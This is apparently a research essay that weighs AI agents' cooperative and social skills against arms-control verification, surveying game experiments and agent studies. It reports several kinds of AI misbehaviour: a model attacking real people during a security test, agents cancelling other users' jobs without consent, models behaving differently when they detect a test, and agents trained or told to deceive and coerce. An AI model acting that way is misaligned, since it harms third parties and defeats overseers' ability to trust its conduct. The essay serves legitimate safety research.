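A pause helps only if the agent acts on what it has understood. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently attacked even where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for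 other companies' models. An official who asked the model for advice would often have received a correct warning, but the same model, acting as an agent, went ahead with the attack.

### Better reasoning, less cooperation

Making an AI model more capable can change how it treats others, whereas a more sensitive seismograph does not change what its government wants. The clearest early evidence of this effect in AI models came from public goods games, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player gains by contributing less.

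In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told a model that it was in a group of four and had 100 points. It could keep the points or put them into a pool that would be doubled and split equally among the four. A contributor gets back only 50 points for the 100 it puts in, so it always does better by keeping them. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

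OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while its reasoning model o1 (which works through a problem in steps before answering) contributed in 20. Google's two models differed even more, at 100 and 2. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its rate fell to 33 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 99 to 93 when it reasoned at length, so reasoning does not always cause a large drop.

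The habit lowered group earnings over ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. GPT-4o's generosity is not ideal either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would want to use an agent that anyone can exploit.

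Enforcement might help agents cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 15-round game among seven copies of a model. In each round, every agent chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

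| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

In the last row, the agents earned less than if nobody had contributed anything. Their contributions alone should have brought them about 47.5 tokens each. Punishment caused the loss, because it takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, and nothing else in the game destroys value. Here the power to punish, which treaties and contracts need, made the group poorer.

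### Newer models

These studies used models that are now several generations old, and later results are less uniform. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games. The models coordinated about equally well, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot versions of the game.

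A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4 percent. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Benchmarks of ability did not predict these differences. Upgrading an agent may therefore produce a more skillful negotiator with quite different habits.

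The final round of a ten-round game is especially informative because nobody can punish a player afterward. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round.

Arms control was built for partners that behave like Gemini 3 Pro, however alarming that behavior sounds. Washington only needed Khrushchev to expect that a secret test would be detected and would hurt his interests. He did not have to be generous. A self-interested agent can be a good treaty partner as long as cheating has consequences. This supports the view that the precedent carries over, though it makes an agent's cooperation depend on monitoring. It also doesn't help a partner facing GPT-5 Nano, which defected almost regardless of what anyone else did.

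Other tests also suggest that reasoning models are conditional cooperators. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Their cooperation averaged 61.9 with partners who had a good reputation and 41.5 with those who had a bad one, though how the partner played mattered more than reputation. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) calls the evidence on reasoning models mixed and discusses an explanation that would fit both sets of results: better reasoning moves a model toward whatever the stated incentives reward, whether that is defecting or cooperating. If so, Li and Shirado's game, where contributing always leaves the contributor 50 points worse off, would be a poor guide to settings with reputations and contracts.

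### One agent each, or one for everybody

The games have fixed payoffs and a few allowed moves. Paliskara and colleagues used tasks closer to office work. In each task, either one agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The users' requests competed for something scarce, but each request on its own was easy enough for a current model to handle.

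In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that could not cover all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their corrections included before a software release. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, where an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room and then rebook the displaced patient. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

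| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | Better than the single agent for 4 or 8 users |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 95.3 |

In the shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honored the special request about twice as often as teams did.

A coordinator sees every request at once, which explains part of this gap but not all of it. In the clinic runs where a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 failed to book some urgent patients. In 57 percent of those cases, the agent handling the patient had all the relevant facts by its last action. Many of the agents booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

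Communication, one of the cooperative abilities that Dafoe and colleagues want to advance, had uneven effects. Messages helped a great deal with the computing budget, where Opus 5 teams that could not talk reached only 7 percent of the optimum. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0 percent of the time without talking and 69.5 percent of the time with it. According to an AI judge, in more than half of the Claude teams' runs in the orders and bookings, at least one assistant made a claim about a person in its messages that it had no evidence for. The researchers did not check the judge's verdicts against human ones.

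The models also differed in how often their agents interfered with one another. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a developer who picked agents by the group's total output would have favored the ones that interfered.

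### Testing an agent and testing an instrument

Seismologists learned how inaccurate their methods were by setting off explosions in known places. The New Mexico test that seemed to be 130 kilometers underground revealed a large error, which was useful because rock carries waves the same way whether or not anyone is running a test. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, consider this typical of treaty monitoring. Inspectors under the INF Treaty, for example, measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Trained experts can check such measurements independently against objective standards. They argue that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance, and that research into the internal workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

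An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers can monitor agents in real use as well, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes signs, from pre-release tests, that AI systems are losing several of the properties that make monitoring possible.

A model's awareness of a test does not by itself spoil the result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, though one would expect a model that behaves well only when tested to do better in them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its score substantially, and giving it a false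 purpose lowered its score by a similar margin.

Some models seem to behave better when they expect an observer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes a task that tempts agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after the prompt gained a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same change lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Since the added line hints at what the test measures, this may be another case of a model responding to a test's purpose. However, the evidence comes from one task and a few days' work.

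Developers' own figures leave unclear how much test awareness changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness shaping a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. But the company gave almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's behavior changed. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, warns that in the worst case a model capable of deception could recognize a test, appear harmless during it and behave differently once in use.

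Arms control has long dealt with this problem in inspected countries, such as Iraq, which could hide things when inspectors came. It has not had to deal with it in instruments, because an X-ray scanner at a factory gate cannot decide to measure carelessly on some days. An agent with a cooperative skill does the measuring and is also a party whose conduct someone has to verify.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is not enough

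Cecilia Tilli's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives further reasons to distrust simple cooperation games. The games leave out most of what makes real dealings difficult, but adding realism makes it harder to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning. Models respond to a game's wording as well as its payoffs, and they have probably met the classic games in their training data. A model that is poor at pursuing goals may cooperate because it has not noticed that it would gain by cheating. Models can also easily recognize such artificial games as tests.

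Her point about weak goal pursuit applies less now than when she wrote, because Affonso's models came close to the theoretical benchmarks in competitive games. Her other points still apply to most of the game results.

Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents instead. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and, separately, how much of the property a given agent has. She groups the properties under five headings, and the existing experiments already touch on each:

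| Properties | Example of a question | A related result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Does the agent help others at a cost to itself? | Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds |
| Modeling itself and others | Can it judge whom to trust? | Reasoning models cooperated more with partners of good reputation |
| Communication and commitments | Does it deceive, and does it keep its promises? | Assistants made unfounded claims about people in most Claude team runs |
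| Norms | Does it punish someone who has wronged a third party? | GPT-4o did so in 98 trials of 100, and o1 in 59 |
| Strategy | How easily can others exploit it? | GPT-4o lost out to o1 in mixed groups |

Matching results to properties requires inference, which shows why her approach is difficult. Opus 4.6 may cooperate in the last round because it values fairness, or because it fails to realize that cheating then is safe. Affonso could not rule out the second explanation. Only further tests that vary one property at a time could distinguish between them.

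Tilli does not claim that any of these properties is desirable in itself, because its value depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. One weakness she sees in her proposal is that researchers may have to redo work that relied on a badly defined property. She would keep simulated scenarios for checking predictions. If a group of agents with known properties behaved unexpectedly, that would show that the list is missing something.

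### Copies

A government adding a seismic station has to find a site, then build and staff the station. Copying a trained AI model means copying a file, and Fujimoto and Benz count this among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which need large physical facilities.

Abilities also spread to other developers. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. Negotiating skills may not spread as fast as hacking skills, but a developer who teaches an agent to read people should probably expect others to have a similar agent within a year, without any restraint the developer trained into the original.

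A short lag before other agents gain a skill both helps and hurts the case for advancing cooperative skill. If Ana's agent is better at bullying than Ben's, a short lag lets Ben catch up sooner, and Dafoe and colleagues' argument that gains in coercive skill cancel out requires those skills to be widespread. But a short lag also makes the choice to build a skill hard to reverse, whereas the United States could have closed a seismic station that turned out to be harmful.

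Copies of one agent also tend to act alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on the same model had to split their requests between an option called A and an alternative, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. When every agent in a group saw the same number in its instructions, the average fell to 5.12. When each agent saw a different number, the average rose to 7.25, and 9 of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs, compared with none of the groups that shared a number.

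The agents chose A about equally often in both cases, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. The different numbers only kept agents in the same group from all crowding into the same place. Each extra seismograph adds an independent reading of an explosion, but nine copies of an agent may all give the same opinion. An arbitrary number fixed much of the problem without making any agent more skillful, which fits the view that the surroundings matter more than the skill.

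### The reply that sensors have owners too

Defenders of the precedent can object that an agent should be compared with the whole verification system, including the governments that read the seismographs. Those governments had tendencies, even though the instruments did not. As Fujimoto and Benz point out, states themselves run the satellites and electronic surveillance that verify treaties. McNamara and McCone looked at the same number of suspicious events and reached opposite conclusions about whether to sign. The government that wanted better seismographs was also building bombs. An agent is less unusual in this comparison, because both the agent and the system take in information, form a judgement and act on it, and neither is neutral.

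The second half of the reply is that an agent under close human direction is much like a tool. The remedies in *Worse Together* are the strongest support for this. In the clinic, the researchers told the agents not to send urgent patients away with anything other than a same-day visit, to use information relayed by relatives, and to finish a booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5, well above the coordinator. In the software release, Opus 5 agents who knew the manager's priorities did about as well without a team leader as with one. Because a few sentences of instruction can correct these bad habits, they seem more like a tool's poor settings than a fixed character.

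But the researchers wrote those sentences after studying how the agents failed. In the shared orders, a general rule against overriding other people's choices helped the Claude teams less, and they still performed well below the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues also warn against assuming that agents will have a leader or good instructions wherever they meet. In AISI's simulations, the model went ahead with attacks it could describe as harmful.

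Directing an agent closely also takes a lot of work. Suppose Ana's agent makes 40 deals a day and deceives the other side in five of them. If she checks four deals at random, she has about a 43 percent chance of seeing at least one of those five, which is not much better than the odds that divided Kennedy's advisers. If she checks all 40, she can catch every deception she can recognize, but she will have done much of the bargaining work herself.

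An agent under direction serves whoever directs it, which does not make it cooperative. *Same Method, Different Task* cites a finding that populations of newer models produce worse results for society when individual gain takes priority over collective benefit. If Ana tells her agent to get the best price whatever it takes, a tool-like agent will be more dangerous to Ben than one with scruples.

### Evidence that could settle it

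Most of the disagreement is about facts that experiments could establish, starting with the gap between how agents behave in tests and in real use. If that gap were constant, users could correct for it, as seismologists learned to allow for the different rock at the American and Soviet nuclear test sites. But Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in models that most often misstated the test's purpose, which suggests that the bias varies with each model's guesses about that purpose. If tests with a clearly stated purpose predicted real-world behavior in new models too, the case against treating agents as instruments would be much weaker.

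Researchers could test the precedent directly by improving one skill in an agent and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, they could train some copies of a model to infer a partner's wishes more accurately, then have them bargain with trained and untrained partners on behalf of owners who want a fair deal and owners who want to cheat. If joint gains rose and the weaker party was no worse off under either kind of owner, that would favor advancing the skill. If the gains went to the better-equipped side, Clifton and Martin's concern would be justified. To separate the effects of skill from those of incentives, the same agents should also play games that reward cooperation and games that reward defection.

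Cooperative tendencies would need to survive further training by other developers. The foundation lists whether they do among the questions it wants to fund, so the answer is not yet known. One informative experiment would give a well-behaved model to a team that wants a ruthless negotiator and measure how long the team takes to retrain it. If it takes an afternoon, the original developer's training will protect few of the people who later deal with copies of the model.

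Someone could test the effect of human direction by repeating *Worse Together* with instructions written before anyone had seen the agents fail, and with people approving only a fixed share of the decisions. Agents that still came close to the coordinator's performance could reasonably count as tools. If they came close only when a person approved nearly every decision, the reply would hold for agents that save their owners very little work.

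## Whether helpful and harmful uses can be separated

The positions also differ on whether developers can advance the helpful uses of a social skill without advancing the harmful ones. They would differ on this even if an agent did exactly what its owner asked, in tests and in real use.

Prediction is a good test case because inspectors and agents with theory of mind both tell one party what another is doing or planning. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes a simulation game, in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn in advance what the other will do. The motivation is AI agents, since anyone with a copy of an agent can run it in a simulation of the real situation and observe what it does. The paper does not discuss treaties, so the comparisons with arms control are inferences.

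### Checking an AI before trusting it

Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage the money. If the AI behaves, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. On average, Alice gains from trusting the AI only if the chance of theft is below 20 percent. But if she does trust it, Bobble earns six times as much by stealing as by being honest, so she declines and both gain nothing.

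Bobble then shares part of the AI's code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do. She trusts it if the simulation shows honesty and walks away if it shows theft. In the stable arrangement where they do business, the AI still steals sometimes, and Alice checks only sometimes. If the AI never stole, Alice would save her $7,000 and trust it without checking, and Bobble would then want it to steal. If it always stole, she would walk away without checking.

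Suppose the AI steals with probability d. In thousands of dollars, Alice's average results are:

- if she trusts blindly: 25 × (1 − d) − 100 × d
- if she checks first: 25 × (1 − d) − 7

These are equal when 100 × d = 7, so the AI steals 7 percent of the time. If it stole less often, Alice would never check, and if it stole more often, she would never trust it blindly.

Bobble's incentives determine how often Alice checks. Honesty always earns Bobble, the AI, $25,000. Theft earns it $150,000 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she checks. Honesty and theft earn the same on average when she trusts blindly one time in six, so she checks the other five times. Her average gain is $25,000 × 0.93 − $7,000, or $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. Bobble gets away with theft about once in 86 dealings.

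Being able to check makes cooperation possible, but only if the two start with some trust. If Alice expects the AI to steal at least 72 percent of the time, checking costs her $7,000 for at most a 28 percent chance of earning $25,000, which is worth no more than $7,000. She walks away without checking, so Bobble has no reason to become more honest.

### What the price of checking changes

The same calculation works for other prices:

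| Price of a simulation | How often the AI steals | How often Alice checks | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $25,000 | No deal | Never | 0 | 0 |

If a check costs more than $20,000, it is never worth buying, and the game is the same as it was without checking. Below that price, a cheaper check makes the AI more honest but doesn't change how often Alice checks. She only has to check often enough to keep Bobble from stealing, and Bobble's temptation does not depend on what she pays the programmer. If a fine cut Bobble's takings from a theft to $50,000, she would need to check only half the time.

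In the model, better monitoring helps by making the inspected party cheat less, which is a useful correction to the idea that it helps by increasing the amount of monitoring. The analogy with the test ban is loose, though, because Alice looks before she hands over her money, whereas a seismograph registers a test that has already happened.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of the result. It covers games in which both players would do better than in any stable outcome if the player who can be simulated made an open, binding choice before the other moved. In these games, the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player cannot trust the other, and simulation also allows an outcome that is better for both if it takes few enough resources.

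### When looking ahead hurts someone

Other games turn out quite differently. The table gives four of the paper's examples, to which this report adds the traders and shops to make the payoffs easier to follow. The first number in each pair is the payoff to the player who can look ahead.

| Setting | Without looking ahead | With looking ahead | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bobble (thousands of dollars) | 0 and 0 | 16.25 and 25 | Both |
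| Ana guesses Ben's number | −0.8 and 0.8 | 0.5 and −1 | Only Ana |
| Ana decides whether to open a shop near Ben's | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | Only Ben |
| Ana and Ben start a business | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 | Neither |

In the guessing game, Ben picks a number from one to ten and Ana tries to match it. He pays her 1 if she succeeds, and she pays him 1 if she fails. She normally wins one time in ten. If she can pay 0.5 to see his number first, she always wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games the ability to simulate never hurts the player who has it or helps the other one.

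The shop example is their commitment game. Ben can keep his shop small or expand it, and Ana can open a rival shop or stay out:

| | Ben stays small | Ben expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays out** | Ana 0, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 2 |
| **Ana opens a rival shop** | Ana 2, Ben 1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Whatever Ana does, Ben earns 1 more by staying small than by expanding. Ana knows this, so she opens her shop and gets 2. But if Ben expects her to find out his plans before she decides, he can expand. She then sees that opening a shop would earn her nothing, so she stays out. Ben gets 2 and Ana gets 1. Ana chose to look at his plans and paid nothing to do so, but she would have been better off if Ben had known that she couldn't look.

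In Chicken, a commitment to go straight works only if the other driver finds out about it. An agent known to be very good at predicting people could therefore be easier to push around, because others could count on it to foresee their commitments.

In the business example, Ana and Ben each earn 100, and Ben locks his share behind one of 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. A wrong guess sends Ana to jail, so she leaves his money alone. If she could easily simulate Ben choosing the password, she would steal his share. Ben would expect this and refuse to go into business with her, so neither would earn the 100. The states that kept inspectors out because the inspectors would see too much were in a similar position.

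Making simulation as easy as possible is not always best either. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which one player gets an unfair deal if nobody ever simulates, and the other gets one if somebody always does. Both take part only if simulating takes an intermediate amount of effort. They also show that there is probably no efficient way to work out whether simulation will help in every game, although it is easy to work out for many ordinary games when simulation takes little effort.

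In all these cases, the ability to look ahead is the same, and who benefits depends on the setting. This is true of an inspector's visit as well as an agent's insight, so calling inspection cooperative or theory of mind manipulative doesn't settle the matter. Narrow tools still differ from general ones, though, because governments could choose a seismic station's setting along with the instrument, while an agent that learns to predict Bobble's AI can immediately use that skill in the guessing game.

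### If the AI can tell, or cannot be predicted

The model assumes that the AI cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, or at least cannot act on that knowledge. Evaluation awareness in current models makes this assumption doubtful. Suppose Alice checks every time, but the AI recognizes some simulations, behaves honestly in those, and steals in reality. Bobble then earns $150,000 whenever the AI recognizes the simulation and nothing otherwise. Theft pays better than honesty if the AI recognizes more than one in six simulations.

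Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate, that only one player can run it, and that it predicts even the AI's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops the last assumption, so a simulation reveals only how likely the AI is to steal. The scheme then fails for Alice because Bobble could set the chance of theft just under 20 percent. She would still do slightly better by trusting the AI than by walking away, but her average gain would be too small to cover the cost of the simulation. The paper finds that this weaker kind of prediction can still help if the player who simulates has options between full trust and no trust, or if the players also need to coordinate. It does not produce cooperation if the other player sees the first player's decision before making its own.

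An agent's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation can also be useful. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma who first watch a simulation of themselves. The simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, the device has a 1 percent chance of refusing to start another simulation, which ends the chain. On average there are 99 simulated pairs for every real one, so each agent should think that it is almost certainly simulated and that its choice will influence the pair watching it. Both agents can then sustain cooperation by cooperating as long as everyone in the simulations below them did. A single simulation would not work, because agents who had just watched one would know that they were real.

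The same device also allows extortion. One agent can demand that the other accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations below them is a multiple of ten, about one time in ten, and defect if the other refuses.

### Agents that try to influence each other

Real AI models do not calculate like the players in these games, so it matters what they do when they have a reason to influence each other. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in five settings in *Inter-Agent Influence*. In three, one agent asked another to approve a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report. The reviewing agent had a set of written rules to apply, and every request contained a flaw that gave grounds for rejection. In the fourth, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. In the fifth, two agents did AI research side by side, and one tried to steer the other toward an unproductive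 topic.

In the first four settings, the researchers told the influencing agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. Persuasion meant using arguments and framing without lies or threats. In the fifth setting, they tested only persuasion.

| Instruction | Rise in approvals, three review settings | Got its preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
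|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without any such instruction, the agent got its preferred meeting time in 2.7 percent of runs. Deception worked best throughout. Persuasion and coercion often won the preferred time, but they made so many negotiations fail that the agent gained little on average. With persuasion, negotiations usually failed because the influencing agent rejected a compromise the other agent had offered, which left both users without a meeting.

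The persuasion results suggest that honest and dishonest influence are hard to separate. The instructions forbade the agent to make anything up, yet 57 percent of the persuasion runs in the review settings contained a false claim, compared with 3.5 percent of the ordinary runs. The persuasion runs with false claims produced 62 percent of the approvals that persuasion won. When Smith and colleagues left them out, approvals still rose by 17.7 points. So the agents often went from arguing to lying, and even their honest arguments got flawed requests approved. Part of the rise may reflect persistence, because an influencing agent could continue after a rejection, while an ordinary run ended at the first decision.

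Coercion was easier to separate. Reviewers who rejected a request after a threat named the coercion 80 percent of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 percent of the runs that called for it. Smith and colleagues conclude that developers could be expected to train deception and coercion out of their models, but that persuasion is harder because agents also need it for legitimate work, such as correcting each other's mistakes. This gives some support to the view that developers can separate helpful from harmful uses, though by training an agent's propensities rather than by choosing a harmless skill.

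The study compared instructions, not levels of skill, so its results cannot show whether a more capable agent would gain more from honest argument or from lying. Smith and colleagues also did not control for agents realizing they were being tested, and think the coercion settings assumed unrealistically weak oversight.

### Agents that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program to act for them, and each program can read the other before it moves. This makes a new kind of cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither can gain by submitting something else. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

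Until recently, the idea that AI agents could predict each other's behavior by reading code was mostly theory. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. The models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time. It was still right 84 percent of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognizing famous strategies by name. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

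Agents running on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other, rewriting them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some agents had instructions to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The honest agents mostly wrote defenses against their opponents' tricks. Only the deceptive ones regularly wrote code meant to mislead its reader. The deceptive and purely selfish agents took advantage of the honest ones, though only moderately.

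Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the types that earned more than average kept growing in number. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents could last, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can collect each other's coins, the purely selfish agents took over from any starting mixture. The same model could read its opponent's code in both games, so whether honesty survived depended on the game. They studied only two-player games in which the code was fully visible.

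In independent work, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had language models read other agents' code and improve their own in response. The method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. Because coordination was the goal in these tasks, the results are little evidence of how agents would use the same skill when they would gain by exploiting a partner.

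### Training agents to read minds

Both sides argue most about theory of mind, which researchers have recently begun to train into agents, measuring the results. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained an agent to reason about its partner's mental state in whatever way best served its goals in a conversation. The agent achieved more of its goals and kept better relationships with its partners. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, added components to a small model that made it consider possible objections and predict how strongly its listener held them. The model became more persuasive than much larger ones, with a relative gain of 39.4 percent. Its training does not depend on whether the claim it argues for is true.

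More theory of mind does not always help agents coordinate. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents do worse when the depths to which they reason about each other do not fit together. For example, when two agents meet at a narrow door, both get through if one goes ahead and the other expects this and waits. If the first also starts to reason, expects the other to go ahead, and waits, neither gets through. Mu and colleagues address this by having an agent estimate how deeply its partner reasons and adjust to it.

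*Readable Minds* (2026) shows that lasting memory can be enough for deception to appear in language-model agents. Over long sessions of poker, only agents with memory built detailed models of their opponents and used them to deceive. Bluffing is part of poker, so this is not evidence of bad character. But a developer could not solve the problem just by leaving out memory, because agents also need it to reward partners who have treated them well.

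The most informative experiment trained both kinds of behavior at once. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used games such as Werewolf, in which a majority tries to find hidden players who are trying to avoid discovery. They trained a small model on three of these games, first to imitate winning players and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning. They also tested it on three games it had not trained on.

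| Behavior | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 rounds of reinforcement | After 240 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes for a hidden player, trained games | 41% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| Majority votes for a hidden player, new games | 38% | 47% | 64% | 65% |
| Hidden player accuses someone it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Hidden player states something it knows is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |

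Training improved both cooperation and false accusation. The model also learned to deceive more carefully, telling fewer outright lies, which other players could check against the game record, and making more accusations that they could not refute. A similar shift occurred outside the games, in conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. From the end of imitation learning to the end of reinforcement learning, the share of conversations with outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 percent, while the share with evasions or half-truths rose from 27 to 45 percent. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly.

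One result gives some support to the idea that helpful and harmful uses can be separated. Over 180 rounds of reinforcement, the model's win rate against an opponent it had not faced in training rose from 40.8 to 57.2 percent on the majority side but stayed at 37.5 percent on the hidden side. So only the cooperative skill carried over to the new opponent. But He and colleagues suspect that training against more varied opponents might teach deception that carries over too. The evidence also comes from one family of models, and a repeat of the training lost its gains on the new games.

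Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model to negotiate for its owner in six settings, because friendly models tended to reveal their owner's private information and give in too easily. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619. Its score as a buyer in a marketplace rose from 0.174 to 0.838. The price there only divides a fixed amount, so in any deal the buyer's gain is the seller's loss. In other settings, such as job negotiations over salary, holidays and workplace, both sides can gain by giving up what they care about least. In both kinds of setting, the training rewarded only the owner's result.

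Hua and colleagues also separated two parts of theory of mind: working out what a partner wants and predicting what it will do next. Only predicting the next move was associated with better negotiation results. A mediator looking for a deal that suits everyone needs to know what people want, but an agent seeking the best price can do well by knowing when the other side is about to give in. Training agents to win negotiations may therefore strengthen the part of theory of mind that is less useful for finding joint gains. This is a guess from one result, but it is testable.

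### How to measure what a skill favors

None of these studies reports both how much a skill adds to two parties' joint gains and how much it lets one party take from the other. Researchers could measure both with the test already suggested, in which copies of a model trained in one skill bargain for fair and ruthless owners. The comparison copies would get an equal amount of unrelated training, and both groups should bargain with partners that neither has met.

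Let G be the rise in the total result when both agents have the skill and their owners are fair. Let H be the loss to a partner without the skill when the other agent has it and a ruthless owner. If a share q of dealings are of the ruthless kind, the shared gains outweigh the losses to victims as long as G × (1 − q) is greater than H × q. The break-even point is:

q = G / (G + H)

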